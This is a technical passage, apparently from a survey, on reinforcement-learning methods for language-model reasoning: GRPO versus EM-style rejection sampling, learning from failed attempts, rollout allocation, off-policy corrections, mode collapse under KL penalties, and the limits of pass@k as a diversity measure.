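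*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the largest public study of these weightings. It covers models with 7, 32 and 35 billion parameters trained on programming and software engineering, though the largest uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. In the software engineering tasks, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation mostly turned medium questions into easy ones, while MaxRL concentrated on harder questions.

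Decugis and colleagues also varied which pass rates received the most training signal. Pass@100 was highest when the signal peaked at pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4. With unlimited attempts, MaxRL's signal peaks near zero, which would seem to be too low. With $N$ attempts, however, the total weight on correct attempts averages

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^N.$$

This peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26 for 8 attempts, 0.17 for 16 and 0.04 for 128. The finding is therefore compatible with MaxRL in small groups, but suggests that large groups may put too much weight on the hardest questions. With the 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, however, pass@k kept improving as the number of attempts per question rose to 128. The two studies differ in model size, task and training method, so it is unclear which result holds more generally.

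The best weighting may also change during training. Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, which adjusts the weights according to the current pass rate and the randomness of the model's output. At every $k$, it beat the best fixed weightings they tried on a set of competitive programming problems.

No comparison of log-likelihood weighting with standard reinforcement learning on a frontier-scale model appears to be public.

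## How much do failed attempts and fresh samples matter?

Comparisons between the two accounts usually also change whether the model trains on failed attempts and how fresh its samples are. Rejection sampling trains only on correct attempts and often takes them from an older version of the model, while GRPO also trains on wrong attempts and samples from a nearly current model. Neither account requires these choices. TRICE maximizes a likelihood and still learns from failed attempts through its control variate, while plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 gets no gradient from them.

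An early comparison varied the use of failed attempts and the freshness of samples together. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K with PPO and with expert iteration, a form of repeated rejection sampling. Expert iteration reached 48% accuracy with the 7B model and 53% with the 13B model, while PPO with a reward only for correct answers reached 44% and 51%. Both methods needed at most about a million samples. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that PPO had no advantage because neither method explored far beyond the solutions that the starting model already wrote. Later experiments separate the two factors better.

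### The cost of a first success

A first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$.

GRPO also gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt succeeds, because every reward equals the group mean. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $N$ attempts therefore gives no signal with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$.

| Pass rate | Average attempts to first success | No signal from 8 attempts | No signal from 64 attempts |
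|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.8% | almost never |
| 10% | 10 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% | 53% |

Many of these questions would give a signal in a larger group. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1.5B model that solved 26.5% of a set of training questions with one attempt, and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. After some reinforcement learning, the model was right on all 4 of 4 attempts for 35.3% of the questions, but on all 256 of 256 for only 10.2%.

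### Training without the failures

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that sampled four attempts per question from the latest version of the model. Its version of REINFORCE rewarded correct attempts with +1 and wrong ones with −1. The table shows average accuracy in percent on three mathematics tests.

| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
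|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection sampling | correct attempts | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Rejection sampling with probability ratios and clipping | correct attempts | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | all attempts | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | all attempts | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without equal-reward groups | remaining attempts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The better version of rejection sampling came within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. The model's entropy, the randomness of its choice of tokens, fell much faster than under GRPO. The paper attributes the slowdown to this drop, since a less random model produces fewer kinds of solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the entropy steadier and improved later results on Llama.

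To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, the researchers changed one component at a time on the Llama model. Removing groups whose four attempts were all wrong helped most. Removing groups whose four attempts were all correct did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO did better mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group mean also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, yet REINFORCE with only this change reached no higher reward than plain REINFORCE and moved further from the starting model. The experiment is therefore good evidence for dropping all-wrong groups from REINFORCE, but weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

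### Training on nothing but failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one model only on its correct attempts and another only on its wrong attempts, to make those less likely. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
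|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on failures came close to GRPO at pass@1 and did better at pass@256. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to one to four problems, but the MATH results show a similar pattern.

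It may seem strange that a model can learn to be right without ever training on a right answer. However, the two kinds of training have the same average gradient. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average scores of correct and wrong attempts. The average score over all attempts is zero, so

$$p\,\mu_+ + (1-p)\,\mu_- = 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -(1-p)\,\mu_- = p\,\mu_+ = \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

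The left side of the last equation lowers the probability of wrong attempts, and the middle raises the probability of correct ones. The two differ in the effect of each individual sample. In the toy question, each trace has its own adjustable log-weight.

| Sampled trace | Probability | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pushed up | 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| B, pushed up | 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
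| C, pushed down | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

When each row is weighted by its probability, the first two rows add up to +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25, the same as the third row alone. But each correct sample also pushes down the other correct trace, so with few samples, chance can favor one solution over another. A wrong sample raises both correct traces in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation at the level of single tokens. Their runs made several updates per batch, and the averages match exactly only for the first update.

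The same identity shows that groups in which every attempt is wrong contribute useful information. For a question with a 10% pass rate, four attempts, and rewards of +1 and −1, they supply 36% of the average gradient. Removing them still helped REINFORCE, probably because they added more noise than signal.

Training on failures depends on a good starting model, because it can only move probability to text that the model was already reasonably likely to produce. Zhu and colleagues tested two Qwen models, both already strong at mathematics.

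### How many attempts should each question get?

Most methods make the same number of attempts at every question. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, used the EM account to derive a better allocation. Their method, GVM-RAFT, estimates the E-step gradient for question $i$ from $n_i$ attempts as

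$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n_i p_i}\sum_{\text{correct } z} s(z).$$

An average of $n_i p_i$ attempts are correct, so this estimate is unbiased. Its variance is at most $G_i^2/(n_i p_i)$, where $G_i$ measures the typical length of a correct trace's score. One more attempt at question $i$ lowers this bound by about $G_i^2/(p_i n_i^2)$. For a fixed total number of attempts, the sum of the bounds is smallest when this reduction is equal for every question, which gives

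$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

For example, with 32 attempts and two questions that have equal $G$ and pass rates of 50% and 1%, an even split gives a total bound of $6.4G^2$. The best split, about 4 attempts for the first question and 28 for the second, gives $4.1G^2$.

This rule would allocate most of the budget to questions that are far too hard or have a wrong recorded answer. Yao and colleagues therefore replace $p$ under the square root with $p + 0.001/p$. The table shows the effect, relative to a question with a 50% pass rate and the same $G$.

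| Pass rate | Attempts without the correction | Attempts with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 0.7 |

On five mathematics tests, the allocation raised the average accuracy of a 1.5B model from 36.4% to 39.6% with rejection sampling and from 38.1% to 40.4% with GRPO. For a 7B model, it made almost no difference with rejection sampling (49.1% either way) and added 0.8 points with GRPO. Yao and colleagues report that the 1.5B model learned two to four times faster with rejection sampling, but they measure speed in updates, which leaves out the extra pilot attempts the method makes to estimate each pass rate. In the run with the twofold speedup, it made eight pilot attempts per question and then an average of eight more for training, so the saving in computation may be small.

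In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also minimize gradient variance but reach a nearly opposite rule. For the leave-one-out method, they find that the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)/(n-1)$, which makes the best number of attempts roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question with a 1% pass rate then gets about a fifth as many attempts as one with a 50% pass rate, whereas GVM-RAFT's uncorrected rule gives it seven times as many.

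The disagreement comes mainly from the objective. GVM-RAFT estimates the gradient of $\log p$, which is $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$. Multiplying $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ by $1/p$ gives $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is close to $1/\sqrt{p}$ for hard questions. Hard questions should therefore get more attempts if one maximizes $\log p$ and fewer if one maximizes $p$.

Nguyen and colleagues predict each question's pass rate from earlier results on similar questions, which adds only about 1% to training time. They use these predictions to decide how many attempts each question gets. With an average of eight attempts per question, this raised a 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 3.4% to 9.7%, compared with 6.8% for a rule that favored questions with low predicted pass rates. A 7B model also improved on AIME 2024, but its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 changed little.

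### Sampling until something succeeds

A pilot stage can easily misjudge hard questions. At a pass rate of 1%, eight pilot attempts all fail 92% of the time, and a method that relies on that result then ignores the question. *Reinforce-Ada* criticizes GVM-RAFT for this and offers two alternatives. One keeps a running estimate of each question's pass rate and prevents the estimate from reaching zero. The other keeps sampling each question until it has enough successes, which gives hard questions more attempts without estimating $p$.

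The version that was most accurate in most tests keeps sampling until it has both correct and wrong attempts, up to 32 per question, then trains on four of them. It brought a 1.5B model to 47.6% average accuracy, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with 4 attempts and 47.3% for GRPO with 16. The version that sampled only until it had enough correct attempts reached 46.1%. Requiring wrong attempts also helped the other three models, but by less than half a point each. Wrong attempts become rare late in training, so this version takes longer and longer to find them.

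With the extra sampling, each update took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO update with 4 attempts on the 1.5B model, and 1.6 times as long on a 7B model. The experiments also left out every question that the starting model failed 16 times in a row, so they do not show what happens when many questions are nearly impossible.

More recent methods tend to make fewer attempts at such questions. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, make pilot attempts at three times as many questions as they need and continue only with those the model solves between 12.5% and 75% of the time. With 64 or 128 attempts per question, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many attempts as their method to reach the same accuracy. With 16, it needed between 1 and 1.4 times as many. The method in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)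 also makes fewer attempts at questions that repeatedly produce equal rewards.

### Correcting for older samples

PPO and GRPO use probability ratios to correct for samples from an older model, while EM needs no such correction. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, adding these ratios with clipping improved rejection sampling by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. Adding them without clipping did worse than leaving them out, so a few extreme ratios can probably do more harm than leaving slightly old samples uncorrected.

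*Training Large Language Models to Reason via EM Policy Gradient* (Xu, 2025) combines the two accounts. The E-step samples traces from the previous round's model, and the M-step raises their reward-weighted log probability without ratios or clipping. Xu also smooths the rewards and subtracts a baseline, so if half the attempts in a batch are correct, for example, correct attempts get a weight of +0.23 and wrong ones −0.23. The negative weights let the method learn from failures, as GRPO does. However, the EM lower bound assumes that no weight is negative, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

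In eight comparisons on GSM8K and harder MATH problems, this hybrid scored higher than GRPO in seven. In one of those seven, the GRPO run failed completely and scored 0.4%, so that result is weak evidence about how the methods compare. In the other six, the hybrid led by 0.5 to 3.9 points. Ratios and clipping may therefore be unnecessary when samples are only one round old.

### How old can samples be?

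Older samples usually make GRPO worse. When *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) raised the number of updates per batch of samples from 4 to 16 on Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy fell for GRPO and two of its variants. *BAPO* (2025) found that older samples made entropy fall faster and training less stable. Some systems avoid the problem by keeping samples fresh. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) used one such system, PipelineRL, which updates the model's parameters while it is still generating samples.

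In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates on each set of samples, where about 4 is common. With normal clipping, more and more tokens stopped contributing, and accuracy levelled off early. With much looser clipping, the model learned quickly, so the old samples still contained useful information, but the model then collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong attempts that the current model would no longer write. Suppose the 50th token of a wrong trace has become 10,000 times less likely since the old model wrote it. The current model would then almost never reach the 51st token. An exact correction would shrink the update for the 51st token accordingly, but GRPO uses only that token's own ratio, which may be close to 1. It therefore keeps lowering the probability of text that the model no longer produces, which can damage the rest of the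 model's behavior. Ignoring the tokens that follow the very unlikely ones prevented the collapse, while ignoring only the very unlikely tokens did not.

Their method, μ-GRPO, discards an entire wrong attempt if it contains such a token, but keeps all correct attempts. It needed four rounds of sampling for 4,096 updates, while standard GRPO needed 1,024 rounds. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average. Its schedule of a few large sampling rounds, each followed by a long period of fitting, resembles ReST-EM's, but μ-GRPO still learns from most of its failed attempts.

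## Why would training settle on one way of reasoning?

Models that train on their own correct answers often end up writing fewer kinds of solutions. In the toy question, traces A and B both reach 180, and the untrained model writes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. Both earn the same reward, so a model's expected reward is 1 whether it always writes A, always writes B, or writes each half the time.

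*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over all such models. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward alone collapses a model, which holds when a single output has the highest reward. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, the objective allows collapse but does not require it, so something else must cause the collapse.

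### Targets that keep the ratio

An exact EM step keeps A four times as likely as B, and so does the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general rule for any two traces:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_2)} + \frac{r(z_1)-r(z_2)}{\beta}.$$

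When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so the ratio equals the reference model's at any penalty strength. A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum but also keeps this ratio.

The paper's title may therefore seem surprising, but GX-Chen and colleagues have two situations in mind. In the first, rewards differ slightly and the penalty is weak. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other if the two started out equally likely. In the second, rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favors one correct answer. If the reference model writes one solution 1,000 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this inherited imbalance as collapse because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. They are right by that definition,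 but in the second case the objective only preserves an existing imbalance and doesn't remove variety that the reference model had.

In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) similarly object that the penalized optimum raises the probability of rare correct traces only in proportion to their starting probability. In the toy question, no correct trace can more than double in probability.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the target is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward of 1 for answering either "1" or "2" in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended up with only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored. A target that favors 1 might explain those runs, but not a run that settles on 2, because the optimum never favors the initially less likely answer.

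Changing the target did help. The paper's method, MARA, gives rarer correct outputs a bonus that exactly offsets their lower starting probability. In the toy question with $e^{1/\beta} = 9$, B's reward would rise from 1 to about 1.63, and A and B would each have a probability of 0.47 at the optimum. With MARA, many runs on the number task produced the two answers about equally often.

### Gradient ascent favors the commoner trace

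Suppose each trace in the toy question has its own adjustable log-weight, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling. The gradient of the pass rate with respect to one trace's log-weight is

$$\pi(z)\,\bigl(r(z) - p\bigr),$$

which gives the same average changes as before: 0.2 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.25 for C. The EM step adds the same amount, $\log 2$, to the log-weights of A and B. Gradient ascent adds four times as much to A as to B, so A gains on B even though both are correct.

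The table shows the result of training with exact gradients and very small steps. This result follows because $1/w_A - 1/w_B$ stays constant during training, where $w$ is the exponential of a trace's log-weight.

| Pass rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 93 |

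Maximizing $\log p$ does not change this. Its gradient is the same vector divided by $p = 0.5$, which gives 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, so training passes through the same probabilities at a different speed. The same holds for GRPO's weighting and for any other objective that depends only on the pass rate.

If MaxRL keeps more variety than GRPO, the benefit must come from something this calculation leaves out. One candidate is how training weights different questions. With many attempts per question, GRPO gives a question with a 99% pass rate ten times the weight that maximum likelihood does, and moving from 90% to 99% triples A's lead over B. A method that gives less weight to nearly solved questions would stop earlier on this path, while A's lead is smaller. The other candidates are finite sampling, which makes the updates noisy, and shared parameters, through which training on one question changes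 the traces for another.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general form of this dynamic in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first outcome's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially.

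For the toy question, the predicted direction is right but the predicted speed is wrong. The advantage of a correct trace is $1-p$, which shrinks to zero as the model improves, so the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return, but a KL penalty in the objective breaks that condition. If A's lead exceeds four to one, the penalty pushes it back, though slowly if the penalty is weak.

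To fix this, they divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. In the toy example, the changes become 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and −1 for C, and training settles at a probability of one half each for A and B. This treats A and B as different outcomes. If the outcome is the final answer, A and B are the same outcome, 180, and the correction doesn't balance the two ways of reaching it.

### A forward-KL step towards a moving target

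Minimizing the forward KL is supposed to make a model cover every solution. With a yes-or-no reward, each policy-gradient update is a forward-KL step towards the model's current posterior. In the toy question, the posterior minus the current probabilities is 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, which is the gradient of $\log p$.

The collapse happens because training recomputes the posterior after each step. A step of size 1 along this gradient raises the ratio of A to B from 4 to 5.4. If the target stays at 0.8 and 0.2, further steps raise the ratio to about 6.3, and then it falls back towards 4, because B is now further below its target than A is. But if training recomputes the posterior from the updated model, the new target has a ratio of 5.4, so the ratio doesn't return to 4 and each step raises it further.

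*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) describes each REINFORCE update as one gradient step on the forward KL from a reward-weighted copy of the current policy. The paper also defines a version that minimizes this divergence completely before recomputing the target. In the toy question, that version moves straight to 0.8 and 0.2 and stays there, as EM does. EM and policy gradients can therefore share a local gradient and still end with different mixtures of solutions, because the result depends on how long training fits each target as well as on which divergence it minimizes.

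### Losing a solution by chance

EM preserves the ratio only if it uses the whole posterior. Suppose rejection sampling accepts four traces for the toy question. All four are A with probability $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. If they are, a flexible model that fits them exactly will never write B again.

Repeated rounds make the loss worse. If each round fits the model exactly to four fresh correct traces, B's share stays at 20% on average over many runs, but individual runs drift towards using only A or only B. The average probability that two random correct traces differ falls by a quarter per round, from 0.32 to 0.08 after five rounds. Accepting more traces slows the drift. With ten, the cap that ReST-EM used, B is missing from the accepted traces 11% of the time, but a solution that makes up only 2% of correct traces is missing 82% of the time. Deduplication, as in the LLaMA experiments, also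 works against the drift.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a related result for policy gradients. Even after a model stops making mistakes, its diversity cannot rise on average and generally keeps falling. Suppose the toy model writes A with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.2 and C never. Every attempt earns a reward of 1, so the average gradient is zero. But a single update reinforces whichever trace the model happened to sample:

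| Sampled trace | Probability | Change to A | Change to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The changes average to zero, but one step of size 1 still raises the distance from an even split, measured by KL divergence, from 0.223 to an average of 0.285. The divergence is a convex function of the log-weights, so random changes with zero mean raise it on average.

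This proof covers rewards of 0 and 1 without a baseline. Under GRPO or the leave-one-out method, a group with only correct attempts produces no update, so the drift stops once the model is always right. TRICE's control variate reduces the drift in the same way. With any of these methods, the model can still lose solutions earlier in training.

Wang and colleagues tested their theory with a one-layer transformer that had to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. When trained by policy gradient without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different correct paths it wrote kept falling until only one remained for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs declined along with the number of paths. A KL penalty preserved more paths but limited training accuracy, because it stops a rare correct path from either vanishing or becoming much more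 common.

Q-learning trains the network to predict the future reward of each possible next step. With feedback on every step, all valid next steps approach the same score, so the scores don't favor any one of them, and the method kept more variety at high accuracy. It failed almost completely when the only reward was for the completed path, so this advantage depends on being able to check individual steps.

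A solution can also be too rare to appear in training. The paper on SAGE cites a theorem that reverse-KL reinforcement learning cannot make a correct trace likely if the starting model produces it too rarely for it to appear in the available samples. This is most convincing for a single question considered alone, because with shared parameters, training on other questions can make an unsampled trace more likely.

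### When the direction of the divergence matters

The usual description of reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering comes from models too simple to match their target. If the target has two separate peaks and the model is a single bell curve, minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimizing the forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible model reaches the same two-peaked distribution with either divergence, because both are zero only when the model equals the target. They also warn that adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward does not make the whole update a forward-KL gradient. Filtering methods such as STaR come closer to a forward-KL gradient because they train on samples used in place of samples from the target.

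Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame GRPO's loss of variety on the reverse KL. Maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$ minimizes the reverse KL to a target proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. They argue that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, this target shrinks to the single best trace. But in the toy question, A and B earn the same reward, so the target approaches one half each, the most varied possible distribution of correct traces. The argument better fits tasks with a unique best solution. For yes-or-no rewards, the softmax dynamics and sampling noise better explain the loss of variety.

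The direction of the KL divergence does matter if training stops early. Suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.792, 0.198 and 0.01, and the model has drifted to 0.985, 0.005 and 0.01. The forward-KL gradient raises B's log-weight at a rate of 0.193. The reverse-KL gradient raises it at a rate of only 0.019, because B rarely appears among the model's own traces. Both would eventually restore B, but a short run would recover much more of it with the forward KL. KL-penalized reinforcement learning multiplies the reverse-KL gradient by $\beta$, so a weak penalty slows recovery further.

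A weak penalty also lets a small gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety. For example, one model might assign probabilities of 0.744, 0.186 and 0.07 to A, B and failure, while another assigns 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. The first keeps the four-to-one ratio of A to B and passes 93% of the time. The second almost never uses B but passes 98% of the time, and it scores higher under the penalized objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.15. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. Training can therefore favor a nearly collapsed distribution if it cannot reach the ideal one.

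Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny sequence model that generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model's last token can depend on the second but not on the first, so the model cannot represent the target, which spreads probability over all nine correct sequences in the base model's proportions. The forward-KL solution covered these sequences but was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. KL-penalized training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 with $\beta = 0.2$, and 97% on 000 alone with $\beta = 0.1$.

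The limited model explains why most of the nine sequences disappeared, but not why 111 and 222 did. The same model could write 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions and always be correct. That solution stays closer to the base model than writing only 000, so it scores higher at every penalty strength. Gradient ascent did not reach it, probably because the most common sequence gained fastest, as trace A does in the toy question. Dymetman also tested a model flexible enough to represent the target exactly, and it too collapsed under a weak penalty when training began from the base model. Starting from a solution trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

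## Do mass-covering methods keep reasoning diverse in practice?

Models trained with mass-covering methods usually solve more questions when given many attempts than models trained with plain GRPO. It is much less certain that they also reason in more varied ways, because nearly all the experiments measure pass@k, which depends on how often a model is right and not on how it reaches its answers.

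### A lead that disappears with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The paper also tested models on programming and on questions about images. With one attempt per question, the trained models were more accurate. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

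A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training changes a model's pass rates on two questions from 10% and 2% to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the starting model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts. At 64 attempts, the starting model reaches 86%, while the trained model stays at 50%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of questions with pass rates near 1 and the number the model never solved. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

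Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's traces a high probability, although that check covered only two problems. By contrast, a 7B model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than its starting model, however many attempts each was given.

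Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, and raising the number of training attempts per question from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. Raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the starting model's recovered only part of the loss, so lower entropy cannot be the whole explanation.

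### Longer training and other starting points

Other training runs have produced gains at large k. In *ProRL*, Liu et al. (2025) trained for longer and report that their models beat the starting models at many values of k, including on tasks where the starting models failed on every attempt. The gain depended strongly on the length of training and on how well the starting model did. Liu et al. suspect that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too soon. MaxRL also improved pass@k over the starting model in most of its tests.

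*BroRL* (2025) increases the number of attempts per question to hundreds and reports further gains after ProRL's method had levelled off. This fits the account that solutions disappear by chance, since a correct trace with a probability of 1% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly.

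The crossover still appears in recent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14B Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a clear advantage up to 64 attempts, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. These results suggest that the crossover is a common outcome of short, narrow training rather than a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

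### How many of the answers are lucky guesses?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits right answers reached by wrong reasoning. On AIME, random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would answer 64% of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a second model judges the reasoning correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using up to 1,024 attempts. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scored higher at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. It showed no such gain on Minerva, and on two easier tests the starting model already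 reasoned correctly within a few attempts.

The judge was an 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. The judge may still favor the trained model's more explicit style of writing.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read traces themselves. They found at least one sound trace for five of six AIME 2024 problems that the starting model rarely solved. They found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes every test by luck. Guessing therefore probably explains much of the crossover on AIME but not the one in programming.

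### Pass@k does not count methods

For one question with pass rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which depends on the model only through $p$ and so doesn't measure how many methods it uses. In the toy question about 15 × 12, a model that writes trace A half the time and never writes trace B has the same pass@k as one that writes A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. If the model always writes A, its pass@k rises to 1.

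Over a whole test, pass@k also depends on how pass rates vary between questions. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 50% on every question, and another always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with eight attempts the first reaches 99.6% while the second stays at 50%. A model that tries several approaches to an unfamiliar problem is more likely to resemble the first model, which is why researchers treat pass@k as a sign of diversity. But a model that uses one method throughout and makes random arithmetic slips could get the same scores as the first model.

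### Replaying the starting model's solutions

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a mass-covering penalty to stop a model from forgetting solutions. Before training, the starting model attempts each question eight times. If it solves a question at least six times (seven for Qwen models), the question counts as mastered, and the method stores correct traces for it. The model trains on the remaining questions with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the penalty. On the mastered questions, it receives no reward and is only penalized for moving away from the stored traces.

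The forward-KL penalty here amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own correct traces, so the method mixes rejection sampling into reinforcement learning. The stored traces stay fixed while the model changes, which avoids the shifting training data of ordinary policy-gradient training.

A second version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, $m = \tfrac12(\pi_\theta + \pi_{\text{ref}})$:

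$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, m).$$

The two versions differ in how strongly they push up nearly forgotten traces. The forward KL gives every stored trace the same upward push, 0.01 at the penalty strength used in the experiments. The Jensen-Shannon penalty, at its own setting, gives a push of 0.02 to a trace whose probability has halved but only 0.004 to one whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

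The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write SQL database queries. Spider is a second SQL dataset that the model did not train on. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per question. All figures are percentages.

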